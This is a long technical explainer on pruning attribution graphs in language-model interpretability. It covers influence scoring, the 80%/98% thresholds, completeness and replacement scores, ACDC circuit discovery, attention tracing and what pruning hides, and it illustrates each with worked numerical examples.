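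Gotz and colleagues interpret this as false confidence, but their data hardly support that. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the people without warnings had rated the dataset as slightly more biased than the others did. Everyone was also told to look for changes as part of the tasks. Someone exploring data for another purpose would have less reason to check for them, so the study may well understate how often such shifts go unnoticed.

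Graphs are often filtered by degree or something close to it, and many other attributes vary with degree. For example, keeping only court rulings with a minimum number of citations probably leaves an older set, because older rulings have had more time to collect citations. A reader of the filtered graph might conclude that courts rely mainly on old cases, when the filter has removed most of the new ones.

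## How are attribution graphs of language models pruned?

Ameisen and colleagues prune attribution graphs by scoring each node on its influence, which is the sum of the strengths of all paths from that node to the output. A threshold on edge weight alone would work badly, because a strong edge may lead to a feature that hardly affects the output. Their program keeps the highest-scoring nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then the highest-scoring edges between those nodes until they account for 98%. Public tools have adopted both numbers as defaults.

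### Adding up the paths

A made-up graph with six nodes illustrates the calculation. The output, which is the model's next word, receives +6 from feature A, +3 from feature B and −1 from feature C. The prompt has two tokens, T1 and T2. T1 is A's only input, T2 is C's only input, and the two tokens contribute equally to B.

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, so C's −1 becomes 1.
2. Divide the weights of each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1. The output now gets 0.6 from A, 0.3 from B and 0.1 from C. B gets 0.5 from each token, and A and C each get 1 from their only token.
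3. Multiply the scaled weights along each path to the output, and add up the paths. T1 reaches the output through A (1 × 0.6 = 0.6) and through B (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15), so its influence is 0.75.
4. If the graph has several candidate outputs, average each node's scores, giving more weight to the more probable outputs.

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
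| A | 0.60 | 67.5% |
| B | 0.30 | 82.5% |
| T2 | 0.25 | 95% |
| C | 0.10 | 100% |

In a graph with thousands of nodes, a program does the third step with matrices. Let N be a table of the scaled weights, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each source. N² then holds the strengths of all two-step paths, N³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. Their sum is

P = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

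where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The shortcut on the right is the matrix version of the rule that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x). The sum comes to an end because edges in an attribution graph only run forwards through the model, so no path can loop. A node's influence is the entry in the output's row and that node's column.

A node's influence score is also the chance that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. At each node, the walk follows one incoming edge, chosen with a probability equal to its scaled weight, and it stops at a node with no inputs. If there are several outputs, the walk starts from one of them, chosen in proportion to its probability, so a feature that matters only to an unlikely word gets a low score.

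Ignoring the sign of the weights affects the ranking. T2 raises the output by 1.5 through B and lowers it by 1 through C, a net effect of 0.5 out of 8, or about 6%. Its influence is 0.25, however, because the sizes of the two effects are added regardless of sign. This is reasonable if the reader wants to see everything that took part, including features that held the output back. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. C's influence would then be zero, and no threshold below 100% would guarantee keeping it.

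### What 80% of the influence means

The influences in the example add up to 2.0 rather than 1, because every backward walk visits two nodes. A long path therefore adds more to the total than a short one with the same effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues say their threshold can be read only very roughly as a percentage of influence on the output, and the extra weight given to long paths is one reason for caution.

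Suppose that 49% of an output's input comes from a single feature, which gets its own input from one token. The other 51% comes through a chain of nine features that starts from another token. Each of the ten nodes on the chain has an influence of 0.51, and each of the two on the short route has 0.49, so the influences total 6.08. The chain's nodes rank first and account for 84% of this total. A threshold of 80% therefore removes the whole short route, although that route supplies nearly half of the output's input.

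Real graphs have many overlapping routes, so the effect is probably much milder, but long chains do occur. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one version of their graph had a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. That version used per-layer features, which write only to their own layer. The cross-layer features they preferred, which can write to every later layer, reduced the repeated steps to features in the first layer. On another analogy about capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

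### Cutting nodes, then edges

In the six-node example, the 80% threshold is 1.6. T1 and A total 1.35, and adding B brings the sum to 1.65. The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published keeps nodes while their cumulative share is at most 80%, so it keeps T1 and A. Neuronpedia, a website for making and reading these graphs, documents its file format in *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*. The rule described there keeps the smallest set of nodes whose share reaches 80%, so it also keeps B. A difference of one node rarely matters in a graph with hundreds, but in this example the first rule drops a feature that supplies 30% of the output.

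The example also ranks tokens and features together, but tools differ on this. A program has to exempt the output nodes from the ranking, since no path leads from an output to itself and its score would be 0. Mazur and colleagues also exempt error nodes in their graphs of an image generator, and rank features and inputs together. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a program that ranks only the features. Its default threshold is 95%, which typically reduces 600–5,000 features to 200–700.

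Because of these choices, the same threshold can give quite different graphs in two tools, even for the same prompt. If we rank only the features in the example, their total is 1.0 and A accounts for 60% of it. At a threshold of 80%, the pseudocode's rule then keeps only A, while Neuronpedia's keeps A and B. If error nodes are also ranked, a few large ones can take up much of the 80%, leaving less of it for features.

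The program then prunes the edges. It rescales the inputs to each remaining node so that they sum to 1 again. It scores each edge by multiplying its rescaled weight by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the highest-scoring edges until their scores reach 98% of the total. In the example with T1, A and B, removing C has raised A's share of the output's visible input to two thirds and B's to one third. The edges from A to the output and from T1 to A score 0.67 each, and the two edges on the route through B score 0.33 each. All four stay, because each of the weaker edges makes up a sixth of the total.

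Most edges in a real graph are so weak that many can be removed while keeping 98% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues report that the default settings typically reduce the number of edges by a factor of about 500 and the number of nodes by a factor of about ten. Much of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes in the first step. If edges were spread evenly, keeping a tenth of the nodes would keep about a hundredth of the edges, and the second step would only have to reduce them by another factor of five.

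Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of 80% and 98% "arbitrary" and say they made it by hand, weighing the loss of important paths against the need for a graph that people can read. *CIRCUS* (2026) treats this choice as a source of uncertainty and prunes the same graph under many settings.

### Completeness

To decide how much to prune, researchers need to measure how much the remaining graph covers. Ameisen and colleagues use two measures, completeness and replacement, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines. Completeness is the share of a node's inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on influential ones. Replacement is the share of paths from the tokens to the output that run entirely through features. When scoring a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the removed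 nodes as error nodes.

In the example with T1, A and B, the output gets 90% of its original input from nodes that remain. A still has all of its input, and B has half, because T2 is gone. With the output weighted at 1 and the two features by their influence, completeness is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.87

The replacement score is 0.75, because the remaining paths carry 0.6 through A and 0.15 through B. If the program also removes B, the completeness score falls to 0.75 and the replacement score falls to 0.60.

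A path with one missing step counts partly toward completeness but not at all toward the replacement score, so the gap between the two scores grows with path length. On a test prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for cross-layer features, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer features. Longer paths can explain most of the difference in replacement scores. For cross-layer features, if each backward step has an 80% chance of avoiding an error node, a walk of 2.3 steps avoids them all about 60% of the time. For per-layer features, with 78% and 3.7 steps, the figure is about 40%. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so this is only a rough check, but both estimates are close to the reported replacement scores.

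Ameisen and colleagues show how the graph changes with the node threshold for another prompt, in which the model has to complete the acronym of the invented International Advanced Security Group.

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The table gives no strong reason to stop at 0.8. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 28 nodes and 0.12 to completeness. Raising it to 0.9 adds another 82 nodes and 0.13. The gain becomes small only beyond 0.9, where 99 more nodes add 0.04. A researcher studying one prompt for an afternoon could reasonably prefer the 137 nodes at 0.9 to the 55 at 0.8. Someone looking through dozens of prompts might choose the 27 at 0.7, especially since participants in Yoghourdjian and colleagues' study already struggled with dense drawings of 50 nodes.

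This is one short prompt. Across their test prompts, Ameisen and colleagues could generally reduce the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of completeness. The number of nodes needed to keep a given share of the influence depends on how evenly the influence is spread among them. Mazur and colleagues saw this in their image generator, which processes the image and the text of the request in separate streams. They kept 80% of the influence in both. Graphs for features in the text stream were smaller than those for the image stream before pruning but larger afterward. In the image stream, a few strong features had most of the influence, so a small fraction of the nodes was enough to reach 80%.

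A pruned graph may be small because influence was concentrated in a few features or because the person who made it chose a low threshold, so a small graph doesn't necessarily mean that the model did something simple. Completeness helps to distinguish the two cases, since a small graph can still score well if influence was concentrated.

### Does influence predict what happens in the model?

Pruning by influence makes sense only if high-influence nodes matter more in the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in turn and measuring what changed.

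They first measured how much each ablation changed the model's probabilities for the next token, and compared this with three possible scores for the ablated feature: how active it was, the weight of its direct edge to the output, and its influence. Influence predicted the effect best, followed by the direct edge and then activity. This test bears most directly on pruning, because the program ranks nodes by their influence on the output. It supports using influence rather than the simpler scores, although the text doesn't give the strength of the correlations.

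In the second test, the researchers ablated one feature, measured how much the activity of each later feature changed, and compared that change with the first feature's influence on the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. In the plotted examples, few pairs of features had high influence and no ablation effect, or the reverse.

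Influence is therefore a fairly good guide on average, but less reliable for comparing any two particular nodes. With a correlation of 0.72, it will put many pairs with similar scores in the wrong order. This has little effect on nodes far above the threshold, but near the threshold, which of two nodes is kept may be close to chance.

The pair test probably overstates the agreement, for two reasons. First, it ignores sign, so it can count a pair as agreeing even when the graph shows one feature exciting another and the ablation shows the first suppressing the second. Second, Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention patterns stay fixed, as they do in these experiments, an ablation is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because both measure the same fixed connection. Indirect effects are therefore the real test, but the 0.72 covers both direct and indirect effects.

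### Building only the part that matters

Pruning normally starts from the full graph, which takes a lot of computation to build. For each active feature, the program must calculate backwards through the model to find what contributed to it. The computation therefore grows with the number of active features, and so with the length of the prompt.

For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use an adaptive version that never builds most of the graph. It starts by computing the inputs of the output nodes. In each round, it estimates the influence of every node found so far, picks the most influential ones whose inputs it hasn't yet computed, and computes those inputs. It stops once it has done this for a set number of nodes. Until it computes a node's inputs, it treats that node as an error node, which has no inputs.

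In the six-node example, the program would first find A, B and C, with influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It would explore A and find T1, then explore B and find T2. If the limit were two features, it would stop there. T1 would have the correct influence of 0.75, but T2 would have 0.15 instead of 0.25 because the path through C would be missing.

The adaptive version resembles the greedy algorithm that van Ham and Perer use to grow a view from a court ruling, and it has a similar weakness. Suppose a feature D is the only input of 100 other features, each with an influence of 0.005. D's true influence is 0.5, so it should rank near the top. But the program can't find D until it explores one of the 100 features, which all rank near the bottom. After it has explored ten of them, it still gives D a score of only 0.05. An influential node that acts through a few strong features is much easier to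 find. Unlike van Ham and Perer's method, the adaptive version revises its estimates as it goes, so D would rise quickly once the program had explored enough of the 100 features.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar limit on the number of features. Without a limit, long prompts slow the calculation and make the table of edges too large to handle. The PyPI page for a packaged version of the library lists a default maximum of 7,500 features. If about a hundred features are active at each token, a prompt of 75 tokens reaches that limit. For longer prompts, the program selects which features to include before the reader sets any threshold.

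### One threshold or a share for each layer

The program ranks nodes from all layers together by influence and cuts the list at one point, so some layers may keep too few nodes. If the most influential features are all in late layers, the pruned graph will show plenty of detail near the output but little of the earlier computation that led to it.

Tan and colleagues can avoid this by pruning each pair of layers separately. Their graphs explain why a model chose a wrong token over a right one. Each node is the model's whole internal state for one token at one layer, rather than a feature, and each edge's weight measures how much of the final preference passed along that edge. They use two pruning rules: one applies the same threshold to every edge in the graph, and the other keeps a chosen share of the total weight between each pair of layers.

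The difference shows up when weights are larger in one part of the model than in another:

| Edges | Weights | Fixed threshold of 1.5 | 75% share for each pair of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two late layers | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Keeps 8, 4 and 2 | Keeps 8 and 4 |
| Between two early layers | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | Keeps nothing | Keeps 0.8 and 0.4 |

The fixed threshold removes every connection between the early layers. The program's final step deletes nodes with no path to the output, so it also removes any node that could reach the output only through those connections. Tan and colleagues recommend a fixed threshold only where weights are of similar size throughout the model. The share for each pair of layers compares an edge only with others between the same two layers, much as the disparity filter compares a route only with others at the same airport.

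But a guaranteed share also has drawbacks. The program will keep the strongest edges between two layers even if almost nothing important happens there, and in the drawing they may look as significant as any others. Losses can also accumulate along a path. If the program keeps 90% at each of ten steps, and the cuts are independent, only about 35% of the original total remains on unbroken paths, far less than a reader who sees "90%" in the settings might well expect.

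Ameisen and colleagues handle differences in scale at a different step, by dividing each node's inputs by their total. A feature with weak inputs therefore counts as fully explained by them, just like a feature with strong ones. Under their scoring, a chain that runs through both sets of layers in the table would lose no influence because of the small early weights. This makes their single threshold less crude than Tan and colleagues' fixed one. Layers can still be unevenly represented, but only where the graph shows uneven influence on the output. That seems the better default for a general picture of the computation, but a share for each pair of layers would be better for studying the early layers in particular.

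### What readers can change

Anthropic released the circuit-tracer library in May 2025, together with a web interface on Neuronpedia. Users type a prompt and get a graph a few seconds later. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that they had made almost 5,000 graphs with the interface by mid-June. The pruning settings are among the advanced options, so many users have probably never changed them.

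In the library, the user sets the share of influence to keep for nodes and for edges. The PyPI version defaults to 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, while the example in Hanna and colleagues' paper uses 0.8 and 0.95. Another setting determines which outputs the graph explains. By default, the program takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already makes up 95% of the probability.

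Once the graph is open, the user can make the filter stricter and watch the graph shrink, much as with a dynamic query. Hanna and colleagues' program prunes the graph before writing the files that the interface displays, so the on-screen control can remove more nodes but can't restore those already pruned. To see them, the user has to prune the original graph again with a higher threshold, which keeps more nodes.

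Neuronpedia's file format can keep a pruned node's name in a separate list if the node affected where the model directed its attention. The node doesn't appear in the drawing, but a reader can find it among the connections by clicking on the attention feature it affected.

Readers follow edges mainly by clicking. When a reader selects a node, the interface lists the nodes that contribute most to it and those it contributes to most. For a feature, the interface also shows passages in which the feature was especially active, so the reader can work out what the feature responds to and label it. Pinned nodes appear in a separate panel as a smaller graph with its own weighted edges. The web address stores the pinned nodes and groups, so a colleague who opens the link sees the same selection.

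In one of Hanna and colleagues' own graphs, this selection leaves a diagram of 12 boxes. The prompt is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model, Gemma-2-2B, completes with "Austin". The link to the graph sets the pruning threshold to 0.6, well below the default. After the program pruned the graph, the researchers used their judgement to choose and group the nodes to display. The link lists 26 pinned nodes, 19 of which belong to five supernodes (groups of similar features) with names such as "Texas" and "capital". The diagram suggests that the model first worked out the state and then its capital.

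Neuronpedia can calculate a completeness score for a selection like this, but it differs from the score in the four-threshold table. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines it as the share of the inputs to the selected nodes that comes from features in the reader's groups, again weighted by influence. Simply leaving useful features ungrouped can lower this score. Completeness scores are therefore comparable only for the same kind of selection.

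Readers can also test a selection by steering, which means multiplying the activity of chosen features and running the model again. Hanna and colleagues took features for California from a second graph, for a prompt about Oakland. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a button that now lets users search for a feature outside the graph and add it to such a test. Readers can therefore test a feature that the threshold excluded, provided they already suspect which one is missing.

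## What does pruning hide from the reader of an attribution graph?

Pruning removes weak nodes and edges, which a reader can restore by loosening the threshold to keep a larger share of the influence. But even the unpruned graph leaves out some parts of the computation: the features that stayed inactive, the reasons attention moved where it did, and whatever happened inside the error nodes.

### Weak features that share a job

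Several features often do the same job, and pruning can remove all of them because it scores each one separately. In the graph for the made-up acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues found six features that promote a D as the first letter, but only one that promotes an A as the second. If a job accounts for 6% of the total influence, one feature doing it alone has the full 6%, but six features sharing it equally have 1% each, and a threshold may remove all six.

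Pruning such a group can also cut a path in the middle. Suppose feature F supplies 60% of an output's input, and feature G supplies the other 40%. G gets all its input from token U. F gets its input in equal parts from three similar features, M1, M2 and M3, each of which gets all its input from token T.

| Node | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.6 | 23% |
| T | 0.6 | 46% |
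| G | 0.4 | 62% |
| U | 0.4 | 77% |
| M1, M2, M3 | 0.2 each | 85%, 92%, 100% |

At the default threshold of 80%, Ameisen and colleagues' pruning rule keeps F, T, G and U but removes M1 and M2, which connect T to F on the main route. T then has no edges and F seems to have no cause, while the weaker route through G looks complete. The completeness score is 0.70, the same as for the 55-node acronym graph in the previous section, and it doesn't show that the gap is on the main route. At 95%, the rule keeps M1 and M2, so T is connected to F again.

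Ameisen and colleagues call it "chain-breaking" when a missing feature stops a researcher from tracing a path further back. They regard it as a bigger risk with per-layer features, which form longer chains. A looser pruning threshold repairs the chain only if pruning caused the break. It can't restore a feature that training never produced.

A threshold can also remove an entire minor path. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some paths compute the approximate sum while another computes its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is still roughly right. If the last-digit path had fallen below the threshold, the graph would have shown only how the model computes the approximate sum, and readers could not have used it to explain how the model reached exactly 95.

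### Parts of a known circuit that automatic methods missed

Readers can't easily tell what a threshold has removed unless they already know what should be there. Researchers have often checked this using a task with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The prompt mentions John and Mary going to a store and breaks off as Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model should continue with "John". GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, each of which moves information between tokens separately, and earlier researchers had identified 26 of them by hand as the circuit for this task. Name-mover heads copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads keep them from picking the repeated name, Mary. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely.

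Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which influenced much of the later work on finding circuits automatically. It starts at the output and works back towards the input:

1. Take an edge, and replace what it carries with the value from a similar prompt about three different people.
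2. Measure how much further this moves the model's output probabilities from the original ones.
3. If the change is smaller than a threshold, remove the edge for good.
4. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier removals still in place.

At a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC found nine heads, all from the known circuit, but none were negative name movers. (The paper contradicts itself on whether the nine included previous-token heads, another known type.) At a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges and found the negative name movers, along with several heads that the earlier researchers hadn't documented. Some of these extra heads may be irrelevant, but Conmy and colleagues point out that the circuit found by hand may also have errors and gaps.

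When step 2 instead measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name, ACDC didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. Removing a head that works against the right answer widens this gap, so the algorithm counts the removal as an improvement.

ACDC has trouble with backups too. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output:

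output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

With both heads on, x and y are 1 and the output is 1. Switching off one head doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes that head, however low the threshold is. Switching off the other head as well changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it, and the resulting circuit shows only one of the model's two heads.

Large models seem to have backups of this kind. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to alter 3% to 10% of the attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku to stop it from repeating a name. When they held the attention of the other heads fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the altered ones.

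Parts that work together can be just as easy to miss. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) used the same task to study a fast method that estimates the importance of each edge separately. When this method removed about 94% of the edges, it lost some of the S-inhibition heads, which score low individually although the task depends on them. The paper's hybrid method first applies the fast method with a threshold that keeps more edges, then uses a slower method that learns which edges to keep as a set. All three methods in the table end up removing about 94% of the edges.

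| Method | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores only | 0.698 | 4 seconds |
| Slow method only | 0.772 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid circuit kept four S-inhibition heads without being any larger. So a reader may not need a bigger graph to see cooperating parts, but the program must evaluate those parts together before it discards any. The evidence comes from one task on one small model, and Gu and colleagues hadn't tuned the first threshold.

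### Inhibition that leaves no trace

The pruning program ranks by size and ignores signs, so strong inhibition stays in the graph. But the reader can't tell from a node's influence score whether the node raised or lowered the output, and has to check the signs of individual edges. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, features about basketball have positive edges to the answer "basketball" and negative ones to "football". Longer paths take more care, because a feature that inhibits an inhibitor raises the output even though both edges are negative.

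Inhibition can also suppress a feature completely, in which case the graph doesn't show it. Suppose a feature receives 4 from one node and −3 from another. Its activity is 1, and the reader can see both edges. If the second node contributes −5 instead, the total is −1 and the feature stays inactive. Attribution graphs include only active features, so the feature and both edges are missing. In Conmy and colleagues' toy model, both heads act by keeping an inner unit at zero, so a graph of its active units would show neither head's effect.

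By default, an attribution graph has no nodes for inactive features, and no pruning threshold will add them. This matters for explaining hallucinations, in which a model makes up an answer. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found that features for familiar people and questions suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone it doesn't know, we need to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

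Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they suspect it matters, but the largest set of features for this model has 30 million, nearly all of them inactive on any one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and looking at features active in at least one prompt in each pair. This works well when the researcher can guess what to contrast. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest searching for features that become active after a single ablation, but they don't report trying it.

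### Why attention moved

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, as the first section described with the example of Aunt Sally. A multiple-choice question shows more clearly what this hides. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, it answers B. The graph traces this answer back to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right, which is the only interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues report that in many such cases their graphs were "essentially useless".

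Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to cover this. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and takes more information from tokens with higher scores. The score depends on the activity at both tokens, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · bⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activity of feature i at the current token, bⱼ is the activity of feature j at the earlier token, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. The full sum also includes constant terms and errors. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens, so the reader gets a ranked list of feature pairs and needs another threshold to shorten it.

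In the multiple-choice example, the heads that carried the letter B were responding to a "correct answer" feature on option B's tokens. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature on option B and adding it to another option, which shifted the model's answer. They then tried to trace how the model had computed the feature, but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

The older graphs can mislead a reader at any pruning threshold because they don't show which attention heads carry each edge. For example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the path led back to rather general features on the word "banana", which didn't clearly explain the different answers. The difference was in the heads that carried the edges, with one set responding when the colour and the fruit match and another when they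 don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The extended graphs still don't explain attention fully. A head's attention to a token also depends on the other tokens' scores, so the head may attend to one token because something lowered the scores of the others. The method calculates these negative contributions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

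By 2026, the public tools had started to include attention. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that Neuronpedia users could make graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The method, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, replaces attention layers with trained features, much as the original method replaces perceptrons. When a reader selects an attention node, the interface lists the features and pairs of features that most influenced its attention.

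The added features also introduce errors. When Kamath and colleagues tried replacing attention layers, errors built up until error nodes dominated the graph. They chose another approach, which makes the steps through the perceptrons less exact. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses trained replacements for both attention and perceptron layers. These replacements explain more than 60% of the variation in every layer's output, but the attention replacements do worse in the middle layers.

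Other researchers have worked on attention directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the comparison between two tokens into a few interpretable parts. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that each head attends to fewer tokens. To cover 90% of the attribution, its graphs needed 3.4 times fewer heads than those of ordinary GPT-2, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens within heads, but they explain the retrained model rather than the original.

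Many new graphs still leave out attention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that process images and text. It holds attention patterns fixed and removes edges whose absolute weight is close to zero.

### Where tracing stops

Any path that a reader traces back to an error node ends there. The reader usually loses part of the explanation, and sometimes all of it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features. They think features fitted the scrambled words badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text.

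A looser threshold might add more error nodes to such a graph, but it can't show what they contain. Better features can help. The largest feature set for the 18-layer research model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku set, so errors are probably a bigger problem in Haiku, which more people would want to understand.

The usual scores don't directly measure what pruning hides. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four types of feature on 100 prompts. The type that reproduced the model's activity worst still had the second-highest replacement score, which is the share of paths that avoid error nodes. It had 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring type, so it offered more paths around the error nodes.

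### How much computation a small graph leaves out

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a model's computation a small graph typically omits, which these examples don't show. The estimates cover ten open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo, and use 5,000 Wikipedia passages averaging 40 words.

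Their graphs use whole components rather than features, and each head has a separate edge for every pair of tokens it moves information between. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has about 5 million edges. The program scores each edge by its size relative to the others entering the same node. It then grows a subgraph greedily from the output, much as van Ham and Perer's program grows a view from a court ruling. To test the subgraph, the researchers set all edges outside it to zero and compare the new probabilities with the original ones.

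| Share of edges kept | Number of edges for the 100-token prompt | What the subgraph reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 5,000 | The most likely next token |
| 1% | About 50,000 | The likeliest tokens, up to 40–60% of the total probability |
| 10% or more | 500,000 or more | Progressively more of the rest |

In one Qwen model, about 80% of the edges in the smallest of these subgraphs came from the early and early-middle layers. Later layers and attention made up a growing share of what the program added after that. Kervadec and colleagues describe this as the model making a rough prediction and then refining it.

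A subgraph can match the model's top word but give the wrong probabilities for the alternatives. Suppose a model gives three words probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a subgraph gives them 70%, 20% and 10%. Both rank the first word highest, but the subgraph has moved 20 percentage points to it from the other two. This may not matter to a reader who wants to know why the model produced that word, but one who wants to know why it almost produced another is missing much of the relevant computation.

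Some predictions also need more computation than others. The models used somewhat more when they were uncertain, with an average correlation of 0.22, and less when the most likely word was a common one. The same pruning threshold can therefore omit little from one graph and much from another.

These percentages are estimates. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that an edge's size doesn't prove that it matters, that setting edges to zero can put a model into states it would never normally reach, and that a better method might find smaller subgraphs. As a check, they removed only the subgraph's edges, except those that carry information forward unchanged. Removing more than about 0.01% of the edges this way made the predictions much worse, so the program had found edges that matter. They suggest 0.1% as a rough minimum size for a circuit, but that figure doesn't apply to attribution graphs,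 which have different nodes.

### Leaving things out on purpose

Pruning leaves things out on purpose, because a graph with everything in it would be useless to a human reader. A page on Neuronpedia describes attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses, which researchers can then test with interventions. This is a good defence of pruning when the claim is about something in the graph. For example, Hanna and colleagues claim that features for Texas lead the model to "Austin", and they tested this by swapping in features for California. Their claim doesn't depend on how many weak nodes are missing.

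It is a poor defence when the claim is that something is absent, or that the visible path is the whole mechanism. From the graph of a made-up answer, a reader might conclude that the model has nothing that would make it decline to answer. The "can't answer" features show that this would be wrong. (A small graph can also mislead when it reproduces the output, which is a separate problem.)

Published diagrams leave out more than the pruning program does, because people choose what to draw. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure their diagrams' sufficiency, which is whether the parts shown would reproduce the behaviour on their own. The diagrams often omit "boring" features that the model needs, such as those that recognise a maths problem in the addition example, so a low score would partly reflect what the researchers found interesting. That is a fair reason not to report a score, but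 readers then have no figure for how much is missing. Where the researchers have published an interactive graph, readers can open it, but loosening its threshold won't change the diagram in the paper.

The researchers suggest a more systematic approach, comparing a family of similar prompts and leaving out the features active in all of them. Readers would then know the rule for what was left out, but the rule would also hide any important step that all the prompts share.

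## Can a pruned graph show a mechanism that does not explain the model?

A pruned graph can reproduce a model's output while leaving out much of how the model produces it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, pruned a small language model in two ways for the same prediction and got a tidy graph of six parts and a tangled one of 150. The six-part graph still gives the right word when everything outside it is switched off, so it passes the usual test of sufficiency, but it fails completely when some of the other parts are switched back on.

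### Two tests for a dropped part

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, the numbers it learned in training. Bushnaq and colleagues split these weights into about 10,000 working parts. Each part responds to one direction in the model's activity and writes to another. The parts, plus a small remainder, add up to the model's own weights, unlike the features in an attribution graph.

To find the parts behind one prediction, a program gives each part an importance between 0 and 1. It then adjusts these values over thousands of steps, trying to keep the right word probable and the importances low. Parts that end up at 0 drop out of the graph. While the program does this, it runs each part at a strength of

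strength = g + (1 − g) · r

where g is the part's importance and r is another number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength, and a part with an importance of 0 runs at whatever r is.

In the all-off test, every r is 0, so the dropped parts do nothing. In the worst-case test, a second program searches for the values of r that damage the prediction most, which can turn some dropped parts fully or partly back on. If a part doesn't matter, the prediction should hold whether the part is on or off. The worst-case test is also not entirely artificial, because all the parts are on in the real model.

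### "The princess lost her crown"

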